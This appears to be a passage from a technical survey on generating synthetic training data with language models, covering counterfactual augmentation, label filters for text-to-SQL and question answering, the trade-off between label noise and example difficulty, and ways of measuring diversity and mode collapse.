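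Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, do something similar with hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions often see certain caregivers, so a student can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. A language model rewrites each note as other caregivers might have written it and leaves the condition unchanged. It can also use the patient's records, because it might otherwise invent a blood pressure reading when imitating a caregiver who usually includes one. Feder and colleagues report better out-of-distribution accuracy than with training methods designed to make the student ignore such cues.

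### The same approach on two tasks

More recent work suggests that how a student trains on the edits can matter as much as the edits themselves. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate the edits. They first removed one part of speech at a time, such as all the verbs, to see which kinds of words affected a classifier's accuracy. They then listed those words in the prompt and asked for as few changes as possible.

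SALAD compares three versions of each sentence: the original x, a counterfactual x⁻, and a copy x⁺ in which a marker for an unknown word replaces a few unimportant words, such as "the". As well as predicting labels, the student learns to represent x as close to x⁺ and far from x⁻, by reducing this quantity:

max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + margin)

Here d is the distance between the student's internal representations of two sentences. The quantity is zero when the counterfactual's distance from the original exceeds the harmless copy's distance by at least the margin.

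The students started from about 1,700 film reviews or NLI examples. The table shows average accuracy on four independent sentiment datasets and on the two sets of difficult MultiNLI examples that Chen and colleagues also used.

| Method | Sentiment, OOD | NLI, OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added examples | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| Random word changes, same label | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Rephrasings by a language model, same label | 89.6% | 74.0% |
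| Counterfactual edits by people | 88.9% | 71.6% |
| Counterfactual edits by a language model | 89.6% | 68.8% |
| SALAD | 92.2% | 74.5% |

With ordinary training, the language model's edits raised sentiment accuracy by four points, but random word changes raised it slightly more. On NLI, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy by almost five points. Fan and colleagues had predicted a difference like this, because sentiment depends on relatively few causal features and an editor is likely to change most of them, while NLI depends on many more.

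SALAD avoided the loss, but it gained only 0.9 points on independent NLI data, compared with 11 points (from 69.9% to 80.9%) on NLI examples edited by people. A classifier for sexist messages also improved more on edited examples. Its accuracy rose from 49.2% to 88.5% on messages that people had edited to change the label, but only from 81.0% to 83.4% on independently collected statements.

The choice of edits may explain some of the NLI loss, but it can't explain all of it. Bae and colleagues only turned entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments, so neutral examples, which have neither label, fell from a third of the training data to about a fifth. But DISCO's data includes edits to and from neutral, and when Bae and colleagues trained on it, OOD accuracy was only 68.0%. Chen and colleagues reached about 79% on the same two tests with DISCO's examples alone, so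 the result probably also depends on how many examples the student gets and how it trains on them.

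## Filtering out wrong labels without losing the hard examples

Generators give wrong answers often enough that most of the methods described so far include a filter. Many of these filters have a model answer the generated question and discard the example if the model's answer differs from the label. This also discards some correctly labeled examples, mostly hard questions, which may be the ones the student needs.

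### What each check misses

The simplest check in text-to-SQL is to run the generated query. This catches invalid SQL and nonexistent columns, but a query that sorts singers in the wrong order still runs. Thaker and Bresler used a stricter check, comparing the query's result with that of a trusted query. Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the same check in *COAL-SQL* to worked solutions from a generator that has already seen the gold SQL, but they don't verify the reasoning that leads to the query.

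Two queries can also return the same result by chance. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for this kind of comparison. To make these matches rarer, *SynSQL* (2026) generated database rows meant to distinguish right queries from wrong ones. Rows from simpler prompts did this less well.

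Round-trip filtering, which *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) applied to question answering, doesn't require a trusted answer. A model answers the generated question without seeing the intended answer, and the example is kept only if the two answers match. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 checks its own questions this way. The check can't distinguish a bad question from one that is too hard for the answering model. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) found that the check discarded questions with good answers. Generating two questions for each answer, so that at least one was more likely to pass, improved the student by about a point.

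Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, compared four filters on 181 generated pairs of questions and SQL queries that people had already labelled. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Filter | Correct pairs kept (of 153) | Wrong pairs kept (of 28) | Wrong share of kept pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 153 | 28 | 15% |
| Small model trained to score pairs | 142 | 8 | 5% |
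| Large language model as judge | 146 | 20 | 12% |
| Large model must reproduce the SQL | 15 | 2 | 12% |
| Generator, after training on the data, must reproduce the SQL | 6 | 0 | 0% |

One filter kept a question and its SQL query only if a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce the query within three attempts. It removed nine tenths of the correct pairs, and the pairs it kept were no more likely to be correct than those kept by a Llama judge of the same size, which accepted nearly everything. The best filter was a much smaller model that scores how well a question and a query match, without having to answer the question itself. It was trained on over 9,000 pairs from BIRD, half of them deliberately corrupted. The queries it kept were no simpler than the unfiltered ones, so it doesn't seem to penalise difficulty.

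The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 28 wrong pairs and the threshold was chosen to suit each filter. The scorer also accepts a query that matches a senseless question, such as one asking for the sum of a column of categories, so a judge still checks the pairs afterwards. *Distill-C* (2025) also combines checks, starting with those that need little compute. It removes SQL in the wrong dialect, runs what remains, and then uses several language models as a jury.

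Another common check has one model answer the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. It misses errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but about as many of these consistent errors. The consistent errors mostly differed between models. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Asking a different model is therefore more informative than asking the same one again. The six-model vote that Bartolo and colleagues used probably falls in between, because its models differed only in their random seeds.

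Human review is the usual standard for judging these filters, but people miss errors too. Zhu, Choi and colleagues had SQL experts check about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set, each in two to four independent rounds, and 61% needed a correction. Their checklist covers ties, duplicates and missing values, which are easy to overlook. The singer query at the start of this report would fail this checklist. If two singers share the lowest age, the query returns only one of them, and in SQLite, the database system BIRD uses, a singer with no recorded age would come first.

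A seed example with wrong gold SQL can pass its error to every variant, and a filter that compares the variants with the seed won't detect it. Correcting the seeds may therefore help more than filtering the variants. A 235-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the corrected examples scored 11 to 16% higher on four tests than one trained on BIRD's published training set. That model is far larger than the usual student. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found similar errors in BIRD's test questions, so Zhu and colleagues used corrected versions of those too.

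### Why cleaner data tends to be easier

The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes keeping only examples that a strong model labels with high confidence, on the grounds that easy examples are likely to be correct. Because this favors easy examples, it can also discard hard ones that are labeled correctly.

Suppose a generator writes 800 easy examples, 4% of them with wrong labels, and 200 hard ones, 20% of them with wrong labels. A filtering model keeps only the examples whose labels it agrees with, which are 95% of the correctly labeled easy examples, 50% of the correctly labeled hard ones, and 10% of the wrongly labeled examples of either kind. The share of wrong labels falls from 7.2% to 0.9%, but the share of hard examples also falls, from 20% to about 10%, which a check of label quality would not detect. These numbers are invented, but the result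 is typical of such a filter.

Keeping the examples on which a model is unsure causes the opposite problem, because a model's answers also disagree when a question is broken. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, examined R-Zero, where one model writes maths questions and another trains on them, using its own most common answer as the label. R-Zero keeps a question only if that answer accounts for between 30% and 80% of the attempts. By the fifth round, 39.5% of the generated questions were valid, but only 27.6% of those that passed the filter were valid.

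To measure how much invalid questions hurt training, researchers built two training sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The student model averaged 49.9% on seven maths tests after training on the repaired set and 46.5% after training on the unrepaired one.

The labels can be wrong even when the questions are valid. A human check of generated questions about images in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that majority voting had correctly answered only 76.4% of the questions it kept. In *VisPlay* (2025), the estimated accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 72% to 61% as the questions became harder. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) tries to remove the least reliable labels but keep moderately hard questions, by discarding any question whose two most common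 answers receive a similar number of votes.

Some label noise may be worth accepting to keep hard examples. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a 9-billion-parameter student model attempt each generated maths problem 16 times, and kept the problems it solved sometimes but not nearly always. The problems it solved least often were also the most likely to be invalid. Even so, training on about 33,000 mostly hard problems raised the score on the test set of MATH, the dataset the seed problems came from, by over 2.5 points compared with training on the same number of mostly easy ones.

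The errors may have done less harm partly because the student trained only on solutions that reached the generator's intended answer, so two models had to agree at least some of the time. R-Zero's labels, by contrast, came from one model. Invalid problems seemed to do more harm as seeds for new problems. Students did worse when Havrilla and colleagues used the hardest generated problems this way, possibly because flawed problems led to more flawed ones.

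### Simple and complex examples in a fixed budget

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested how the difficulty of generated examples affects a student model in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. The students were commercial models, mainly GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could choose the training data but not change how training worked. Each training set started as 10,000 SNLI examples. The researchers replaced up to 500 of these for each of the three labels with generated examples, making the set at most 15% synthetic.

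GPT-4o-mini wrote examples on 51 subjects, from farming to orders on a submarine. In the simple version, the premise and the hypothesis were one sentence each. In the complex version, the premise had four sentences, and most prompts asked for a hypothesis related to two of them. For instance, if a premise says that a submarine surfaced at dawn and its radio was broken, a contradiction could be "With its radio out, the submarine stayed under until noon." GPT-4o-mini then labelled each example eight times, and Stacey and colleagues kept only the examples for which all eight labels agreed.

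They tested the students on eleven independent sets of examples. They counted six as hard because GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them after training on SNLI alone. The scores for trained students are averages over five runs.

| Student and training data | SNLI | Five easier OOD sets | Six harder OOD sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, no training | 85.02% | 83.03% | 64.75% |
| SNLI only | 92.47% | 79.63% | 59.62% |
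| With simple examples | 92.47% | 83.29% | 58.81% |
| With complex examples | 92.26% | 82.24% | 60.87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no training | 82.39% | 79.15% | 76.85% |
| SNLI only | 92.61% | 81.38% | 65.90% |
| With simple examples | 92.54% | 83.63% | 64.40% |
| With complex examples | 92.59% | 83.53% | 68.72% |
| Command R, SNLI only | 91.14% | 82.51% | 59.48% |
| With simple examples | 91.04% | 83.64% | 56.45% |
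| With complex examples | 91.22% | 83.78% | 58.24% |

Simple examples improved all three students on the easier sets and made all three worse on the harder ones. Accuracy on SNLI itself hardly changed.

GPT-4o-mini's whole loss comes from one test set, in which the premise implies the conclusion without stating it. In one example, neighbours whisper about a woman who throws rubbish on her own lawn, and the student has to recognise that they dislike how she keeps it. Accuracy on this set fell from 61.42% to 52.02%. Average accuracy on the other five harder sets rose from 59.3% to 60.2%, and accuracy on the remaining examples from the same source as this set rose from 80.2% to 84.8%. The student may have become stricter about what follows from a premise, as it would if the simple examples mostly stated their conclusions outright. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because Gemini lost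 accuracy elsewhere, mainly on questions about cause and effect.

With complex examples, GPT-4o-mini avoided the loss, and Gemini's accuracy on the harder sets rose by nearly three points. But both models had done better on those sets before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on SNLI had lowered Gemini's accuracy on them by 11 points, and the complex examples recovered about a quarter of that. So the generated data partly reversed the narrowing caused by SNLI, but didn't give the models new abilities.

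GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also learned from examples they had written themselves before fine-tuning, which may have helped to preserve what they could already do. Command R learned from examples written by GPT-4o-mini, because generating its own was too slow, and it lost accuracy on the harder sets with both kinds of examples. Of the three, only Command R learned from a different model's output, as students do in most augmentation methods. But one student isn't enough to show that the source of the examples made the difference, because Command R also differs from the other two in its design and training settings.

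### How much harder, and how often wrong

Stacey and colleagues also tried replacing training examples with harder ones from the rest of SNLI, which already had human labels. They chose examples that the trained student got wrong, that it was unsure about, or that GPT-4o-mini rated as difficult. They read 50 examples of each kind, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and counted the labels that one of the researchers disagreed with.

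| Examples | Difficulty | Wrong labels | Change on harder OOD sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SNLI | 3.84 | 4% | – |
| Generated, simple | 3.40 | 4% | −0.81 |
| Selected, rated difficult | 4.44 | 16% | +0.84 |
| Generated, complex | 4.52 | 12% | +1.25 |
| Selected, student unsure | 5.26 | 24% | +1.45 |
| Selected, student wrong | 5.92 | 54% | −0.23 |

The simple generated examples were as clean as the original data but easier, and didn't help on the harder sets. The misclassified examples were the hardest, but more than half had a wrong label, and they didn't help either. The useful examples were in between in difficulty, and up to a quarter of their labels were wrong. These rates are rough because 4% of 50 examples is only two, and people often disagree about NLI labels.

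The gain from examples the student was unsure about is also in doubt. It shrank from 1.45 points to 0.94 when Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs, and disappeared when they replaced twice as many examples. Keeping only the uncertain examples that the student still labelled correctly, an obvious way to clean this set, lowered accuracy on the harder sets from 61.07% to 59.51%, about the same as with no selected examples. This is the most direct evidence that filtering by what the student can answer removes the useful cases, though most of the difference came from one test set whose scores vary widely between runs.

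### Discarding examples when eight predictions disagree

Filtering by agreement had the opposite effect on the complex generated examples. GPT-4o-mini averaged 60.87% on the harder sets after training on complex examples whose eight labels all matched, and 58.61% when the labels didn't have to match. The filter made little difference on the easier sets.

Most of the gain again came from the implied conclusions, where accuracy rose from 50.34% to 61.42%. The filter added an average of only half a point on the other five harder sets. It also made little difference on a separate collection of simpler generated examples, where a single prediction was presumably right more often.

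The two results are compatible because the labels came from different places. People had labelled the SNLI examples, so when the student disagreed with a label, the student was often wrong. The complex generated examples had no label except the model's prediction. If eight predictions disagreed, the label was little better than a guess, so discarding the example lost less than discarding a human-labelled one.

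The filtering model was also better at hard examples than the student. Stacey and colleagues took the eight predictions from GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning, using a prompt with three worked examples and having the model reason in writing. This let it reliably label some examples that would be difficult for the student, a fine-tuned version of the same model that answers directly. A filter removes fewer useful examples when its model is more capable than the student. This filter still left 12% of the labels wrong, and some of these were presumably errors that the model made all eight times.

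### Generating examples for a target domain

If we know what kind of text the student will have to handle, it seems sensible to generate examples of that kind. Stacey and colleagues tried this with MultiNLI, which has one test set from five types of text, such as fiction and government reports, and another from five different types. They used generated text that imitated the first five types, with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

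The targeted examples raised accuracy on the matching test set from 86.93% to 87.79%, but examples on the 51 unrelated subjects raised it slightly more, to 87.88%. The targeted examples helped more on the test set they did not imitate, raising accuracy from 87.24% to 88.34%. An older version of GPT-3 wrote the targeted examples, which may have made them less effective.

SNLI's premises are all picture captions, so almost any other text may help a student trained on them. When Stacey and colleagues started from MultiNLI's more varied training data, simple generated examples no longer improved accuracy on the easier sets (85.60% without them and 85.55% with them). Complex examples still raised accuracy on the harder sets, from 56.76% to 58.32%.

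## Why generated data repeats itself, and how to measure it

A filter checks one example at a time, so it can pass a thousand correct questions that all ask for much the same thing. Language models often write sets like this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists "Elara" as a name typical of stories by Gemma, Google's family of open models, and "Elias" as one typical of other models. A text-to-SQL generator might similarly keep asking for the five highest or lowest of something.

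Some repetition is normal, because real users also ask similar questions. Showing that a generator repeats itself too much therefore requires comparing its output with a particular population. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that researchers use "mode collapse" loosely, for many kinds of lost variety.

### The effective number of types

Suppose we sort questions into types, for example by the structure of their SQL. The collision probability is the chance that two questions picked at random have the same type. If the types make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the output, it is the sum of their squares:

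C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The inverse of the collision probability C is the effective number of types, which is how many equally common types would give the same C. With 20 equally likely types, C is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, and the effective number is 20. If one type makes up half of the output and the other 19 share the rest equally, C is 0.5² + 19 × (0.5/19)², or about 0.26. The effective number is then only 3.8, although all 20 types still occur.

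*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides a model's collision probability by that of the real population. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the model's output is more varied than the population. If the 20 types are equally common among real users, the lopsided generator has a ratio of 5.3. Whole programs almost never match exactly, so the paper compares them by average similarity instead, based on how many edits it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. The same method should work for SQL.

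A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee useful data. A generator that produces 20 types of question equally often also has a collision probability of 0.05, even if nobody asks those questions. Rare types hardly affect the result. The rare type in the earlier illustration makes up 2% of the real examples and 0.2% of the generated ones, so it adds 0.0004 to C for the real data and 0.000004 for the generated data, a difference too small to notice.

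### Why a few types take over

Generated data repeats itself partly because of decoding, the rule for choosing each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most likely tokens. Ancestral sampling draws from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compares the three on models whose training data is public. Wu and Farnia gave each model the first three to five tokens of a training text and had it write the next two to four. The table shows the effective number of distinguishable continuations, calculated with a measure that is related to the one above but also accounts for the variety of the openings.

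| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Greedy decoding loses about a third of the variety. Ancestral sampling, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities, still produces 8 to 12% less variety than the training data, so part of the gap comes from the models themselves. Because the continuations are only a few tokens long, the gap could be larger or smaller for whole questions.

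Skobelev and Han, working with Fithian, suggest one reason generated data repeats itself. Suppose two answers are equally common in reality, but because of limited training data, one model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% and another gives them 40% and 60%. The errors cancel out on average, but each model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, is 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random errors therefore make output more repetitive. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. A model that starts with nearly equal probabilities for every token produces output that is too varied until it learns which tokens are common.

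Tuning on human preferences can concentrate the output further. Most chat models go through a stage in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to people's tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. A common form of this tuning aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

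where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose two wordings are equally good, and the original model writes them 60% and 40% of the time. If the reward includes a familiarity bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α is four times β, the split becomes 88% to 12%.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the output can narrow even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the original model chooses apples 80% of the time. If the reward for apples is higher by log(70/30), tuning with β = 1 raises that 80% to 90%. With β = 0.1, the model chooses apples more than 99.99% of the time.

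The effect of preference tuning on variety differs between studies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which variety survived training on example answers but fell during preference tuning. After preference tuning, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark. But Skobelev and colleagues cite Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some models lose most of their variety earlier. Skobelev and colleagues also cite Kirk and colleagues, who found a loss of variety in summaries but no meaningful loss in following instructions.

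The way people prompt a generator adds to the repetition. Using the same prompt for every request makes the same few outputs likely each time. If the requests are also separate, the generator has no record of what it has already written. With 20 equally likely types of output, 20 separate requests produce about 13 different types on average. If one type makes up half of the output and the other 19 are equally likely, the average falls to about nine.

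Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, removed near-duplicates within the generated data and between it and the human-written data. To match the size of the human datasets after this filtering, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data.

### Collapse over successive generations

Mode collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a model on real data, then trained each new model only on the previous one's output. Over the generations, the rare parts of the original data disappeared.

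Rare types of example can disappear even if each model copies its training data faithfully. A type that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 37% of random samples of 100 examples, and a model trained on such a sample has no examples of it to learn from. These losses build up from one generation of models to the next. Mode collapse, by contrast, affects the output of even a single generator.

Augmentation usually involves one round and keeps the real examples, so model collapse is less of a concern. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting evidence on whether keeping the real examples prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if the real data stays in the training set and each generation's output is added to it. Dohmatob and colleagues found that replacing as little as 1% of the data with generated text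 can cause collapse. Methods that run for many rounds, such as R-Zero, are closer to the process Shumailov and colleagues studied, because each round's output affects the next.

### Fine-tuning the generator on real examples

Training a generator on real examples should help if its output differs from the real distribution. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and three large opinion surveys. Each model had to answer questions as a member of a given demographic group.

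Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B rose to 2.22 on one survey before returning to near 1.

On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, but the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought the variety of all four models' programs closer to that of the human programs. But only the human programs had to be correct, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

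Their theorem explains why enough training must eventually close the gap:

|C(model) − C(real)| ≤ √KL(real‖model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts real examples than the true probabilities would. The theorem is useful only if KL is small for the whole population, and a good fit to the training examples doesn't guarantee this. If the model gives zero probability to something that occurs, KL is infinite and the limit is useless.

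The limit is also loose. With 20 equally common types, a KL of 0.01 allows the collision probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.15, which would reduce the effective number of types from 20 to 6.7. To guarantee at least 18 effective types, KL would have to be about 0.00003 or lower. The theorem shows the gap eventually disappears, but the experiments are better evidence of how many examples it takes. Someone with 3,000 real examples could also train the student on them directly.

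### Density and coverage

Collision probability says nothing about whether the generated examples resemble real ones. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two scores that compare them directly. An embedding model first turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples are close together. Each real example Xᵢ then gets a sphere, whose radius rᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. For N real examples and M generated examples Yⱼ:

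density = (number of pairs i, j with Yⱼ within rᵢ of Xᵢ) / (kM)

coverage = (number of Xᵢ with at least one Yⱼ within rᵢ) / N

Density is high when generated examples fall where real ones are close together. Coverage is the share of real examples that have a generated example nearby.

A generator can easily do well on density and badly on coverage. Suppose ten real questions lie on a line. Five need only one table and are at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while five need a join and are at 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25. The generator writes the same question ten times, at position 3.2. With k = 2, the spheres around 2, 3 and 4 have a radius of 1, and those around 1 and 5 have a radius of 2. The repeated question is therefore inside three spheres, those around 3, 4 and 5. Density is (10 × 3)/(2 × 10) = 1.5, but coverage is only 3/10 = 0.3.

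A generator that matched the real distribution perfectly would have an expected density of 1, so the repetitive generator scores higher on density here. The perfect generator's expected coverage would be only 0.79, because some spheres would stay empty by chance. With large samples of equal size, expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated examples, which gives about 0.97.

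In a test on images of handwritten digits, coverage fell steadily as zeros gradually replaced the other digits, while an older score, recall, barely changed until more than 90% of the images were zeros. But a real example counts as covered if a single generated example is close to it. Generating more examples therefore raises coverage even if the proportions stay the same, and a rare type can be covered but still badly underrepresented.

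Later work found other weaknesses in coverage and density. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a test in which coverage stayed at 1 while the spread of the generated data increased fivefold. It also found density unreliable with 10,000 samples or fewer, while *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grew.

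Both scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. When Naeem and colleagues measured the coverage of generated recordings of spoken digits, represented as images, it was 0.02 using embeddings from a network trained on photographs and 0.65 using embeddings from an untrained network. An embedding model for ordinary prose could be similarly misleading about questions that are difficult because of the database schema.

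The clearest example of high density with low coverage comes from image generation. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen image generators released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers only on generated images of 200 categories and testing the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, newer generators followed it better and made more attractive images, but the classifiers trained on those images were less accurate.

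Many of the worst generators for this purpose had high density and low coverage. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised their images well, which suggests that most were typical examples of their category. Prompts with detailed captions based on real photographs raised both coverage and accuracy. Unrealistic textures in the generated images were also a problem, and better captions barely improved them. The study therefore doesn't show that newer language models also write less useful training data.

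### Scores that need no real examples

Density and coverage require a set of real examples, which may not exist. The simplest alternative is Distinct-n, the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences. It counts paraphrases as new text. It also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so it is best for comparing datasets of the same size.

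Average embedding similarity is meant to reflect meaning, but it can be a poor guide to whether questions need different SQL. "Who is the youngest singer?" and "Who is the oldest singer?" would probably score as very similar, although they need different queries. Two distant rewordings of the same question would score as dissimilar, although their SQL is identical. For text-to-SQL, it makes sense to measure the variety of the questions and the queries separately.

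Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, turned similarity into a classification problem. Their DCScore treats each of n examples as its own class and calculates how reliably similarity would assign it to that class. If K(i, j) is the similarity between examples i and j, example i contributes

exp(K(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(K(i, j)/τ)

and the score is the sum over all examples. The setting τ determines how much small differences matter. Take two identical examples and a third with zero similarity to them. With τ = 0.1, the identical ones contribute about 0.5 each and the third about 1, giving a score of 2. With τ = 1, the same three examples score only 1.4, so scores are comparable only at the same setting.

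DCScore was tested on datasets generated at different temperatures, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common. It ranked the datasets in almost the same order as their temperatures, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Distinct-n did nearly as well, with correlations of at least 0.97, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more complicated score. DCScore also agreed fairly well with people's rankings, though less so when many examples had the same opening, because the repetition lowered the score but people ignored it.

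None of these scores measures whether an example is correct or resembles what users write, so nonsense can score very well. This matters when people raise the temperature to get more variety because, as Rios-Sialer notes, a higher temperature increases incoherence more than novelty.

### Whether higher scores mean better students

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also trained text classifiers on datasets generated at three temperatures. The generator wrote some of the datasets from instructions alone and others from instructions and a few examples.

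| Prompt | Temperature | DCScore | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 0.2 | 482 | 89.1% |
| Instructions only | 0.7 | 1,745 | 89.7% |
| Instructions only | 1.2 | 2,082 | 90.4% |
| With examples | 0.2 | 1,376 | 70.1% |
| With examples | 0.7 | 1,958 | 73.2% |
| With examples | 1.2 | 2,048 | 73.4% |

Accuracy rises with the variety score within each type of prompt, but the score doesn't help in choosing between types. The least varied dataset produced a student 16 points more accurate than the best student trained on data from prompts with examples. Even with the same prompt, more than quadrupling the score raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

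Zhu, Lin and colleagues controlled variety more directly. For a question-answering task, they replaced some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For a short-story completion task, they changed how many topics the generator could draw on. This gave seven levels of variety for each task, measured by Distinct-5. They trained students with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on real test data (lower loss means better predictions).

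Making the generated data more varied usually lowered the loss, but the same amount of real data always worked better. The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, so a lack of variety can't explain why they did worse. But they were far from the real stories in other ways. The researchers estimated the KL divergence between generated and real stories at 2.5 for the least varied set and 3.0 for the most varied, compared with about 0.01 for the question-answering data. Adding variety seems to have moved the stories further from what the students had to learn.

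Mixing real and generated data gave similar results. When the total size was fixed, replacing just 10% of the real data with generated data raised the loss on both tasks. When generated data was added without removing any real data, the result depended on the task. Adding it to 2,204 real question-answer pairs helped, although the 1-billion-parameter student got worse once about 80% of its data was generated. That student also benefited more from the less varied data. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones gradually made the students worse.

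These are in-distribution tests, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Still, the results fit those of Sterbentz and colleagues, whose more varied but less accurate questions did not help on BIRD. A diversity score can help compare two batches from the same generator and prompt, but it is a poor guide when the batches also differ in accuracy or in how closely they resemble real questions.

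### What training dynamics add

A dataset can contain many types of example and still be too easy. Lago and colleagues checked for this by tracking the probability that a classifier gave to each example's stated label during training. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, confidence is 0.65 and variability is 0.23. An easy example has high confidence and low variability, a hard one has low values of both, and an ambiguous one has high variability.

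The generators were six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the datasets they generated for classifying sentiment in film reviews and emotions in Twitter posts were easier than the human-written ones. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when it explicitly asked for ambiguous examples. Stacey and colleagues did get harder examples by asking for longer premises. A concrete instruction about an example's structure may work better than a request for difficulty.

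Low confidence can come from errors in an example as well as from useful difficulty. When the generators had to mark the grammatical links between words, their examples were much harder than human ones, but many contained invalid structures that the researchers had to repair.

Classifiers trained only on generated film reviews predicted the correct rating out of five for 38 to 43% of real reviews, compared with 58% for classifiers trained on human-written data. On Yelp reviews, an out-of-distribution test, the figures were 38 to 44% and 57%. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since the generators also assigned the ratings and may have rated differently from people.

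Lago and colleagues then trained on only a third of each dataset. With the human data, the third with the highest confidence gave 56.5% on film reviews, almost as good as the whole set. With data from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same selection gave 19.9%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the classifier learned almost nothing from the easiest generated examples, although training may have failed for some other reason. Choosing the third of Gemma's data that the classifier most often labelled correctly during training worked much better, giving 42.4%, compared with 38.3% for all of Gemma's data.

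The difficulty of generated examples also depended more on the classifier than the difficulty of human-written ones did. When the researchers replaced RoBERTa with other models, generated examples tended to become systematically easier or harder, while human-written ones shifted in no particular direction. Anyone selecting generated examples by difficulty should therefore measure it with the small model that will train on them.

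## Ways to make generated data more varied

Several methods reliably make generated examples more varied, but most teams don't test whether this helps the student model handle out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The best evidence comes from text-to-SQL projects that generate new databases and queries instead of variants of old ones.

### Drafting with a base model

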